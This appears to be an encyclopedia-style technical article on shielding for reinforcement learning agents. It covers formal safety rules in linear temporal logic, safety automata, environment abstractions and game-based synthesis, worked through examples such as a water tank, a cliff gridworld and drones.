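# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with formally specified action constraints

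## What a shield is and what it promises

Shielding is a method for making a learning agent follow a safety rule, both while it learns and afterwards. A shield is a small program between the agent and its environment. Engineers compute it in advance from a formal version of the rule and a simplified model of the environment. At every step, the shield lets safe actions through and blocks or replaces any action that might make a violation unavoidable. The method comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of hardware and software. Researchers have mostly applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

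### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position and heading of a car, and chooses an action, such as a slight left turn. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it learns by adjusting this rule to increase its total reward.

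Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. Over a run with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ the agent collects the return

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. At the start the agent has neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to sample them by acting. It divides its steps between exploring (trying actions to see what they do) and exploiting (taking the action that looks best so far).

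A standard exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows why attaching a large negative reward to accidents does not prevent them during learning. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* lays out the exercise as a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and a cliff in the ten cells between them. Each move gives a reward of −1. A fall gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 moves, so the penalty for a single fall is larger than the total penalty for seven such trips.

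Suppose the agent keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each cell, all initially zero, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Every reward in this world is negative, so any action the agent has tried looks worse than one it hasn't. One of the four actions in the start cell, moving right, goes over the cliff, and the agent will take it by its fourth turn in that cell at the latest. The fall lowers the estimate only for that action in that cell. It doesn't change the ten other entries that lead over the edge, one for moving down from each cell above the cliff. Even a penalty of a million would not prevent the first fall, because the agent receives the penalty only after falling.

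The falls continue even after the estimates are good, because learners usually take some random actions to keep exploring. Q-learning, a common algorithm that values each action as if all later moves will be the best ones, settles on the route along the edge. If 10% of its moves are random, it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step beside the cliff, so over eleven such steps it falls on roughly one trip in four. SARSA, a related algorithm that takes its own random moves into account, learns to walk further from the edge and falls less often, but it also learns where the edge is by falling.

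A neural network can generalise from one accident to similar situations, which a table can't do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a network to steer a simulated car clockwise around a block, with a penalty and a restart whenever it hit a wall. The rewards rose during training, but the car was still crashing when the simulation ended. With a shield, the same kind of learner never crashed and learned faster. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring isn't guaranteed to be safe, because it acts on the best of its current knowledge, which may be wrong about a dangerous action.

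### Safety outside the agent

Könighofer and colleagues divide work on safe reinforcement learning into reward shaping, which adjusts the reward to favour safe behaviour; constrained learning, which adds a separate cost function; and shielding. The first two change the policy the agent learns, so the system's safety depends on how well the learning went. A shield restricts the agent's actions without changing the learning algorithm.

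In the cliff world, the shield would remove only "right" in the start cell and "down" in the ten cells above the cliff. The agent could still wander or walk into the outer wall for five hundred moves, but from its first move it could not fall.

Most environments are harder than this because actions have delayed consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to start braking long before it gets there, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A filter that only checked whether the next action causes an accident would let the car keep accelerating until braking could no longer prevent one. A shield has to rule out every state from which the accident is unavoidable, so it needs a model of how the environment can evolve.

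A shield does not need a model of the agent. In an experiment on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues treated the learner as a black box that received only the screen images. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator and corrected the learner's actions. A designer can also put the shield in front of the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from. The computation needed to build a shield therefore grows with the rule and the features of the environment that matter to it, not with the size of the agent's neural network. For a delivery drone, the model of the environment can leave out the temperature and the delivery address. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but add that real applications may have far more.

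A shield can speed up learning, but the effect depends on the task. Könighofer and colleagues compared a shielded and an unshielded learner on a grid where a drone must deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. For the shield's model, they assumed that the second drone actively tries to collide. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent accumulated collisions throughout the early part of training, but eventually learned to avoid them and earned about the same reward as the shielded agent. The shielded agent had no collisions and reached that reward in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone. In Seaquest, the shield left the score unchanged, and they warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning because visits to unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

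These experiments are small simulations, and for their grid worlds Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield an exact model of the environment. The mathematics predicts no accidents under that condition, so their absence is little evidence of how well the method works when the model is only an estimate.

An agent trained behind a shield may never learn which actions are dangerous, because it never experiences the bad consequences of the actions the shield replaces. The assurance of safety applies only to the agent and the shield together, and Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that corrects the agent's choices has to stay in place after training.

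### The conditional guarantee

A shield guarantees that the rule holds at every step, during learning and in use, whatever the agent's policy. This guarantee depends on the rule being the right one, the model covering everything the environment can do, and every action passing through the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove the core of this in terms of traces, where a trace is the sequence of states and actions that a run produces. They take a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and translate it into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace step by step and enters an error state once the trace breaks the rule. A label function $f$ maps each real state to one of finitely many labels, such as "water level above 99 litres". The claim is then that for every trace $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ that the environment, the shield and the learner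 can produce together, the automaton never reaches its error state when it reads

$$(f(s_0), a_0)\,(f(s_1), a_1)\,(f(s_2), a_2) \dots$$

The proof goes roughly like this. The shield allows only actions that lead to states from which the agent can keep following the rule, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. From any such state, at least one action leads to another such state, so the shield always has an action to allow. The rule's error state can therefore be reached only after the environment does something the model excludes. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner picks among the allowed actions, so the guarantee is the same for an untrained network, a well-trained one and a policy that seeks out accidents.

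Shields of this kind also guarantee minimal interference, which means they forbid an action only if, given the model, allowing it could make a violation unavoidable. Without this guarantee, a shield could satisfy many safety rules by permitting the agent only to stand still.

A shield enforces only what its formula states. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. Both rules held, but neither concerns enemies, so the shield did not protect the submarine from them.

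If the model allows behaviour that the environment never shows, the shield is more cautious than necessary, but the rule still holds. If the model leaves out behaviour that the environment can show, the guarantee fails at exactly the events the modeller overlooked. As an example of this gap, Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

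The condition that every action passes through the shield is mostly a matter of wiring for a valve or a steering wheel, but it is harder to meet for software. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper on monitors that watch running programs, uses the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including any that are deep inside the program and easy to overlook. Schneider adds that the program must not be able to alter the monitor's inputs or its internal state.

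No shield exists if the environment can force a violation from the start, because there is then no safe action to allow. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement, for instance by accepting a small probability of harm.

A shield needs an approximate model of which actions are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that this is their approach's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable wherever the set of allowed actions depends on the state. The cliff example supports their argument. An agent with no prior information about where the cliff is can only find it by falling, so any method that prevents the first fall must have that information beforehand. The learning agent is still useful, because the model only has to cover safety, and the agent can learn for itself what makes a route fast or a ride smooth.

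### From security monitors to learning agents

The idea of checking a system while it runs predates its use in machine learning. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "Every request for a file is eventually granted" is not a safety property, because a pending request might still be granted later. Some safety properties cannot be enforced this way either, such as "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because terminating the program does not stop time from passing.

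Control engineers developed a similar idea. In 2001 Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw's doctoral dissertation (2008) describes as an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller, which is more complicated, runs as long as the system stays safe, and the simple high-assurance controller takes over when it doesn't. A shield intervenes on a finer scale, replacing a single action and then leaving the original controller in charge.

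The word "shield" in this sense goes back to Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, who were concerned with hardware designs too complex for anyone to verify. Terminating the system is no use there, because a circuit has to produce an output at every time step. Nor can it hold outputs back until they turn out to be harmless, as some earlier enforcement methods did. Their example is a traffic light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

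1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red.

A traffic-light shield that always showed red to everyone would satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore required the shield to deviate from the original controller only if necessary and as little as possible. When a violation becomes unavoidable, their shield may override the controller for at most $k$ consecutive steps. If the controller errs again within those steps, the shield switches to a mode that enforces the rules without trying to keep the deviation small.

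Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the 2015 authors, extended this to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2017 preprint published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. The main addition was the model of the environment. The hardware shield had to handle any sequence of inputs, which is reasonable when an emergency vehicle may arrive at any moment. But a water tank or a car obeys physics, and a shield that assumed the tank could fill instantly would have no safe action left.

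Könighofer and colleagues, writing in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025, instead credit the step to reinforcement learning to a 2017 journal version of *Shield Synthesis*, and do not list the AAAI paper among their references. They also note that Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method using a theorem prover for continuous systems, and that shielding can be seen as a case of supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables certain actions of lower-level ones.

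Researchers first applied shielded reinforcement learning to computer games, and only recently to robotics and autonomous driving. Könighofer and colleagues call these developments first steps towards real-world problems. The first open challenge they list is how to obtain a reliable model of the world.

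## The safety rule and the finite model of the environment

A shield has two inputs. The safety rule defines which sequences of events are acceptable, and the model of the environment defines which sequences are possible. Both become finite-state machines that read the same trace step by step.

### Writing the rule in LTL

In LTL a run is a sequence of steps, and certain facts hold at each step, such as "the valve is open". A formula combines these facts with the usual connectives of logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and with four operators about time:

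- $G\,x$, "always", means that x holds at every step. $G(\text{level} < 100)$ means that a 100-litre tank never fills up.
- $X\,x$, "next", means that x holds at the next step. $X\,\text{close}$ means that the valve is closed one step from now.
- $F\,x$, "eventually", means that x holds now or at some later step. $F\,\text{delivered}$ means that a drone delivers its package at some point.
- $x\;U\;y$, "until", means that y holds at some step and x holds at every step before it. $\text{red}\;U\;\text{passed}$ means that a traffic light stays red until the ambulance has passed, and also that the ambulance does pass.

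A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first step of a run. Alshiekh and colleagues show this by building a formula up from its parts. The formula $r$ is true of a run if $r$ holds at the first step, $X\,g$ is true if $g$ holds at the second step, and $r \vee X\,g$ is true if at least one of the two is true. Only $G(r \vee X\,g)$ covers the whole run, because it requires that at every step, $r$ holds or $g$ holds at the next step.

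Their running example is a hot water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is, in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The agent controls the inflow valve and has to learn when to open it so that the heater uses little energy. The tank holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and while it is closed nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule is

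$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0)\\
\wedge\;& G(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines require the level to stay between empty and full. In the third line, the condition $\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}$ holds when the valve is open now and closed one second later. The valve must then also be closed two and three seconds from now, so it stays closed for at least three seconds after the switch. The fourth line is the same with open and closed exchanged. The valve's initial setting is exempt because no switch comes before it. Energy doesn't appear in the formula because the shield enforces only safety and leaves saving energy to the agent.

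### How often people get the formulas wrong

The shield enforces the formula as written, including any mistakes, and such mistakes are common. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students in an applied logic course and researchers who had worked with LTL before. They began the project after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

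Writing a shield's safety rule means translating English into LTL, and that direction had the highest error rate. In a survey of 57 students, 47% of the formulas were wrong, as were 47% in interviews with 11 later students. Among 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, 28% were wrong. The error rates for translating LTL into English were lower, at 23%, 24% and 15% respectively. Some of the English sentences were ambiguous, and the students could check only the syntax of their answers, so a working engineer with good tools might do better. But the questions were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, which are simpler than most systems anyone would want to shield.

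The most common mistake was to leave out a $G$. Without its $G$, the third line of the tank's rule covers only the first second of the run, and after that the agent can repeatedly close the valve and reopen it a second later. Another frequent mistake was to attach a condition to the wrong step. Someone who counts from the switch could easily write $X\,\text{close} \wedge XX\,\text{close}$ on the right-hand side of the third line. This seems to add two seconds, but the valve is already closed at the first of them, so the rule would enforce two seconds in total instead of three.

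Students made a different mistake with "until". Half of those surveyed and 9 of the 11 interviewed read "x until y" as not requiring y to ever happen. This matters for shielding because an ordinary shield can enforce the weaker reading but not the correct one.

### Bad prefixes and safety automata

The difference lies in the definition of a safety property. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. For the tank, a run that ends in overflow is a bad prefix, and so is a run in which the valve closes and opens again a second later. Under the weak reading of $x\;U\;y$, a bad prefix ends where x stops before y has happened. Under the correct reading, a trace in which x holds forever and y never happens also breaks the rule, but it has no bad prefix, because y could still happen after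 any finite beginning.

Safety properties can cover a span of time as well as a single moment. Könighofer and colleagues count "every request must be answered within five time units" and "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as safety properties, since a violation can be observed once the time is up. Unlike Schneider's monitors, a shield can enforce such deadlines, because it can make the system answer a request in the last permitted step if answering is an available action.

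Existing algorithms can check whether an LTL formula is a safety property and, if it is, translate it into a safety automaton. The automaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a set $F$ of safe states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state, a label and an action. A trace obeys the rule if the automaton visits only states in $F$ while reading it.

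For the tank, seven safe states and one error state are enough. They only have to record how the valve stands and how long it must stay that way:

| State | Next state after "open" | Next state after "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open, free to switch | Closed, free to switch |
| Open, free to switch | Open, free to switch | Closed, 2 seconds to go |
| Closed, 2 seconds to go | Error | Closed, 1 second to go |
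| Closed, 1 second to go | Error | Closed, free to switch |
| Closed, free to switch | Open, 2 seconds to go | Closed, free to switch |
| Open, 2 seconds to go | Open, 1 second to go | Error |
| Open, 1 second to go | Open, free to switch | Error |

A label for an empty or overflowing tank leads from any of these states to the error state, which the automaton never leaves. The current row of the table contains everything the rule needs from the history of the run, so a shield only has to store that row. A rule about single moments, such as "never hit a wall", needs just one safe state besides the error state.

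### Rules about progress

A safety shield can stop a drone from hitting buildings, but it can't ensure that the drone reaches its destination. Eventually reaching the destination is a liveness property, so no finite prefix of a flight can violate it, and a shield that intervenes only to prevent bad prefixes will never intervene to enforce it.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy that uses only safety properties. The shield keeps the agent out of states from which it can no longer reach the destination, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. If the agent also takes random actions occasionally, it will eventually arrive. Arrival still depends on the agent's policy, however, and a policy that favors hovering in place will keep the drone there until the battery shield makes it return home.

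*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that themselves enforce progress. In one example, a warehouse robot must not drop a parcel and must eventually deliver it. The robot can always delay delivery by one more step without breaking the rule, so there is no particular step at which a shield must forbid the delay. But if the shield allows every delay, the robot may never deliver the parcel.

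Their solution uses strategy templates, which Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) introduced in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*. A template describes infinitely many successful strategies at once by means of local conditions on actions:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- The agent may take a co-live action a few times but must eventually stop taking it.
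- A live group is a set of actions that lead towards the goal. If the agent keeps coming back to the states where these actions are available, it must keep taking one of them.

The last condition turns a vague duty to arrive some day into something that a program can count. The shield works on a finished policy that gives each action $a$ a probability $\mu(a)$, and it assigns a new weight

$$
w(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe,}\\ \mu(a) - \beta\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live,}\\ \mu(a) + \beta\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
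$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken the co-live action in this state, and $n_H$ is the number of times it has visited the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions. The enforcement parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield then sets negative weights to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, removes every action whose rescaled weight is at most a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

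Suppose that at one crossing the robot's policy turns towards the delivery point with probability 0.1 and towards higher-reward work with probability 0.9, and let $\beta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After ten visits without a delivery, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9, so the probability of turning towards the delivery point has risen to 0.55. After 170 such visits, the probability of the other action falls to the threshold $\theta$ and the shield removes that action. With $\beta = 1$ this takes 17 visits. The counter resets to zero once the robot turns towards the delivery point.

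Anand and colleagues prove that a run shielded like this satisfies the rule whenever it starts in a state from which the rule can be satisfied. The guarantee holds on every run or with probability 1, depending on the template. The shield needs to know which moves are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards. The guarantee of minimal interference is weaker here, because the shield sometimes discourages harmless actions. They prove that for runs of any fixed length, $\beta$ and $\theta$ can be set small enough that no acceptable history becomes less likely by more than a chosen margin.

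In an earlier and longer version of the paper, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells on a side. A robot had learned to collect rewards in one region, and the rule required it to keep returning to another. Over 100,000 steps on each grid, the shielded robot visited the required region far more often than a robot whose policy they had only made more random, at a similar average reward. Raising $\beta$ led to more visits and less reward, and reward fell more steeply where the two regions were far apart. They had no access to the closest rival tools, so they compared the method only with their own simple baseline.

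The guarantee is less impressive than it sounds on grids where every cell is reachable from every other. Anand and colleagues point out that on such grids, a policy that gives each action some positive probability will satisfy the rule with probability 1 even without a shield, although the robot will make the required visits very rarely. The practical gain from shielding there is more frequent visits. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that preserve progress by repairing the formal specification itself.

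### Labels and the environment abstraction

To determine when a car heading for a cliff must start braking, a shield needs a model of the car's physics. The automaton for the rule "never go over the edge" contains nothing about speed or brakes, so it stays in its one safe state until the car falls. A car that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 90 metres from 30.

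The finite model of the environment, called the environment abstraction, is an automaton that reads the same pairs of labels and actions as the rule's automaton. It must never enter its error state on a trace that the real environment can produce, whatever actions the agent takes. The error state in the rule's automaton represents something that must not happen, while the error state in the abstraction represents something that the modeller believes cannot happen.

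For the tank, the abstraction follows from the flow rates. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with it closed. The automaton enters its error state if the level changes in any other way. An automaton with no error state would also be a valid abstraction of any environment, but it would be useless because it would allow a half-full tank to overflow within a second.

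The abstraction contains no probabilities. In the grid world that Könighofer and colleagues use, a south-west wind can push a drone that is flying north into the cell to the north-east, where there may be a building. The MDP assigns probabilities to the drone staying on course and being blown off it. The abstraction records only that both outcomes are possible, so engineers can write it down before they have enough data to estimate the probabilities. However, a one-in-a-million gust counts as much as a daily one.

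The driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues shows how much an abstraction can leave out. The car moves 3 pixels per step on a 480-by-480-pixel field and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. Even with positions rounded to whole pixels and headings to multiples of 7.5 degrees, that makes about 11 million states. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and they computed the shield in two seconds. The 60-pixel threshold already allows for some lookahead. The car's tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, so a car that starts to turn 60 pixels from a wall has plenty of room.

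### Too coarse or too large

A small model can also be too small. Alshiekh and colleagues list three labels for the water tank: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99. These are enough to detect an overflow but not to prevent one. Suppose a shield starts with the exact level, 50 litres, and afterwards receives only the label "from 1 to 99". Every second with the valve open raises the highest possible level by 2 litres, every second with it closed lowers the lowest possible level by 1 litre, and nothing narrows the range again. After little more than a minute, the tank could be nearly full or nearly empty, so neither valve setting is sure to be safe. A working shield needs finer readings of the level, and theirs must have them, since it intervenes at particular levels near the top and bottom of the tank.

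A coarse model usually fails by allowing behaviour that is impossible in the environment. The safety guarantee still holds, but few or no actions remain. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. A point circles the origin of a plane at a constant distance, and a disc-shaped obstacle sits in the middle. The system has no choice of actions, and every starting point outside the disc is safe for ever. The paper divides the plane into 16 square cells and models the movement in steps of 1.2 time units. The model includes a transition from one cell to another if at least one point in the first moves into the second in one step. Cells that touch the disc are unsafe, and so is any cell with a transition to an unsafe cell. Applying this rule repeatedly leaves no safe cell. The model doesn't record the exact distance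 from the centre, so it contains paths that drift inwards from cell to cell, which no real point follows.

Smaller cells would reduce the error, but their number grows quickly. A system with eight continuous quantities and ten intervals for each has 100 million cells, and halving the width of the intervals multiplies that by 256. Anand and colleagues could not compute a provably correct shield for a simulated lunar lander, whose state has eight dimensions, so they used a two-dimensional grid of positions and assumed that each control action moves the lander by exactly one cell. With a well-chosen enforcement parameter, the lander came down fast and safely on its pad in 87% of 200 simulated runs. This result is useful, but it has no proof behind it because the model, besides being coarse, leaves out some of the lander's behavior.

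Brorholt and colleagues use the same proof in different coordinates. If the model describes the circling point by its angle and its distance from the centre, the cell boundaries run parallel to both the obstacle and the motion. The distance never changes, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one, and a coarse grid is enough. In their three case studies, such transformations often cut the number of cells by several orders of magnitude. They chose the new coordinates from knowledge of the system in two of the studies and found them with a heuristic in the third.

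## Computing the shield by solving a game

Synthesis turns the rule's automaton and the abstraction into a list of allowed actions for every situation. Alshiekh and colleagues do this with a two-player game in which the environment picks the next label and the system picks the next action. The system must never break the rule. A water tank is not an adversary, but a strategy that works against the worst possible sequence of labels also works for any sequence the tank produces.

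### The product game

The two automata run side by side on one trace. A state of the game is a pair $(q, m)$, where $q$ is a state of the rule's automaton and $m$ a state of the abstraction. For the tank, $q$ records how the valve stands and how long it must stay that way, and $m$ records the water level. In each round the environment picks a label $l$, the system answers with an action $a$, and both automata take a step:

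$$(q, m) \;\longrightarrow\; \big(\delta(q, (l,a)),\; \delta_M(m, (l,a))\big)$$

The system wins if the play stays within the safe game states for ever. Let $Q$ and $Q_M$ be the state sets of the two automata, and $F$ and $F_M$ their safe states. The safe game states are then

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M)\;\cup\;\big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big)$$

The left-hand part contains the pairs in which the rule still holds. The right-hand part contains the pairs in which the abstraction is in its error state because the environment has done something the model excludes. These pairs count as won even if the run has broken the rule. Otherwise the environment could beat every strategy with an impossible move, such as filling the tank from 50 litres to 100 within a second, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such pairs into one "paradise state" from which the system cannot lose.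 A shield that reaches this state in operation no longer blocks anything.

### The winning region

The winning region $W$ is the set of game states from which the system can avoid the error state for ever, whatever labels the environment picks. The algorithm finds it by deletion. It starts with all safe game states, $W_0 = F^g$, and on each pass keeps only the states from which the system can stay inside the current set for one more round:

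$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i \mid \text{for every label } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

Each pass removes any state where the environment can choose a label for which no system action keeps the game within the remaining states. The procedure stops when a pass removes nothing, which must happen because the number of states is finite. The remaining states form $W$.

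Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 overview describes the same calculation as a set of dangerous states that grows backwards from the accidents. In its example of a drone in a south-west wind, the first pass adds the cell diagonally below a building, because the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The second and third passes add cells from which the wind can force the drone into the building in two and three steps.

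Once $W$ is known, the shield is a lookup. In game state $g$, after reading label $l$, it allows the actions

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\, a \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

This list depends only on the current game state and label. According to the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the shield needs no other memory as long as observations are complete and arrive without delay. The shield can also allow every action on the list, because a sequence of moves that each stay in $W$ never leaves $W$. Rules about progress, such as the robot's duty to deliver its parcel eventually, lack this property.

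### The water tank by hand

The tank game is small enough to solve on paper. Suppose the shield reads the level rounded down to a whole litre. Readings from 1 to 99 are safe, 100 is an overflow, and 0 could mean an empty tank. Each second, the reading rises by 0, 1 or 2 if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 if it is closed. The simplest setup pairs each valve state with the latest reading, so that the system moves and the environment then determines the next reading. The seven valve states and 99 safe readings give 693 combinations.

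The first pass deletes the states in which an accident may follow within one second and the valve isn't free to switch. If the valve must stay closed for one or two more seconds, that means reading 1. If it must stay open for one or two more seconds, it means readings 98 and 99. That makes six deletions. The second pass deletes the states that can lead into these six. With two seconds to go, they are reading 2 for a closed valve and readings 96 and 97 for an open one. The third pass finds nothing to delete, so 684 of the 693 combinations are winning. The shield follows directly:

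| Valve state | "Open" allowed at readings | "Close" allowed at readings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–97 | 2–99 |
| Open, free to switch | 1–97 | 4–99 |
| Closed, free to switch | 1–93 | 2–99 |
| Closed, 2 seconds to go | never | 3–99 |
| Closed, 1 second to go | never | 2–99 |
| Open, 2 seconds to go | 1–95 | never |
| Open, 1 second to go | 1–97 | never |

Opening a closed valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres. Opening is therefore safe at 93 litres, since the level can reach at most 99, but unsafe at 94. Closing an open valve commits the system to three seconds without inflow, during which it can lose up to 3 litres, so closing is safe at 4 litres but unsafe at 3.

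These limits agree with those of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shield keeps the valve from being opened above 93 and, when the tank runs low, holds it open until the level is at least 4. Their product game has 602 states after merging, which would match six valve states times 100 levels, plus one error state and one paradise state. They also point out that a forbidden action might have turned out fine. Closing the valve at 3 does no harm if nobody draws water, but the shield must keep the tank safe even if someone does.

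For a 7-litre tank, the same calculation deletes every state. The safe readings run from 1 to 6, and opening the valve can add 6 litres, so a closed valve can never safely reopen. The tank may drain if the valve stays closed and may overflow if it stays open. No shield exists for this tank, and the engineer learns this before building anything. An 8-litre tank is just large enough for a shield to exist.

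### Correctness and minimal interference

In the game, the correctness argument outlined earlier is an induction over the steps of a run. Synthesis checks that the initial game state lies in $W$. By the definition of $W$, at least one action leads back into $W$ whatever label arrives, and the shield allows only such actions, so the run never leaves $W$. The rule's automaton can therefore reach its error state only if the abstraction has reached its own.

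The same step shows that the list of allowed actions is never empty. This relies on the order of moves in the game, where the system knows the current label before it acts. The proof also assumes that every action in the game is available in every state, which holds for a valve with two settings but not for a robot that can't always turn left. Finally, the environment must carry out the action that the shield recorded. If the valve sticks open after the command to close, the shield keeps counting down the seconds as if the valve were closed, while the tank fills.

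To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield that allowed a blocked action would be unsafe in some environment that fits the abstraction. They construct an environment whose states are pairs of an abstraction state and a label, and which moves from each state with equal probability to every next state that the abstraction permits. After a blocked action, the environment player can force a violation using only permitted moves. A violation of a safety property occurs after finitely many steps, and each of those steps has a positive probability in the constructed environment. Allowing the action would therefore create a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards.

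In the environment constructed for the tank, the reading stays the same or falls with probability 1/2 each when the valve is closed, so closing the valve at 3 would empty the tank with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. When the valve is open, the three possible rises have probability 1/3 each, so opening it at 94 would cause an overflow with probability 1/27.

The theorem therefore compares the shield with others that must be safe in *every* environment that fits the abstraction. It does not show that the shield is as permissive as the real environment would allow. If the household never draws more than half a litre per second, the tank could safely close its valve at 3, but the shield would still forbid it. Getting a more permissive shield requires adding that fact to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the abstraction has no dead ends, meaning states from which every continuation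 eventually contradicts the model. With dead ends, the environment player could win by following a path that no real environment can complete, and the shield would block actions unnecessarily.

### The size of the game

The running time of the calculation grows linearly with the size of the game graph, because a program needs to look at each transition only once. For every combination of state and label, the program counts the actions that still lead into the current set. When it deletes a state, it lowers the counters of the states that lead there, and when a counter reaches zero, it also deletes the state that counter belongs to. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second on a desktop computer. A grid of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds, and a grid of 9 by 9 cells took 2 seconds. The smaller grid probably took longer because its rule also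 forbade the robot to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, which the automaton has to count.

The difficulty is the size of the game graph, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With $n$ variables of $k$ values each, there are $k^n$ states, a problem known as state explosion. A drone on a 20 by 20 grid has 400 positions, three drones have 64 million joint positions, and five have about $10^{13}$, which take about 1.3 terabytes to store at one bit each. Adding rules can also multiply the number of states. Ten independent rules whose automata have three states each can need a combined automaton with 59,049 states.

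The 2025 overview cites a paper by Jansen and colleagues for its figure of billions of states. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a case study from that paper. The shield took about six hours to compute on a standard laptop, looked ten steps ahead, and covered a single adversary. The program combined the results for four adversaries at runtime. If the figure of billions refers to this kind of problem, it may not mean that anyone solved a single game of that size.

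Splitting up a problem like this is the usual way to make it smaller. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses an earlier method that splits one shield for a whole team of agents into a separate shield for each. The separate shields, however, are in general strictly more conservative than the joint one. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow crossing where either may go but not both. A joint shield can let either robot go while the other waits. Separate shields that don't communicate have to fix in advance which robot always waits, or make both wait. Shields can also be compressed to take less storage, and *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does this by turning shields for finely divided continuous states into decision trees.

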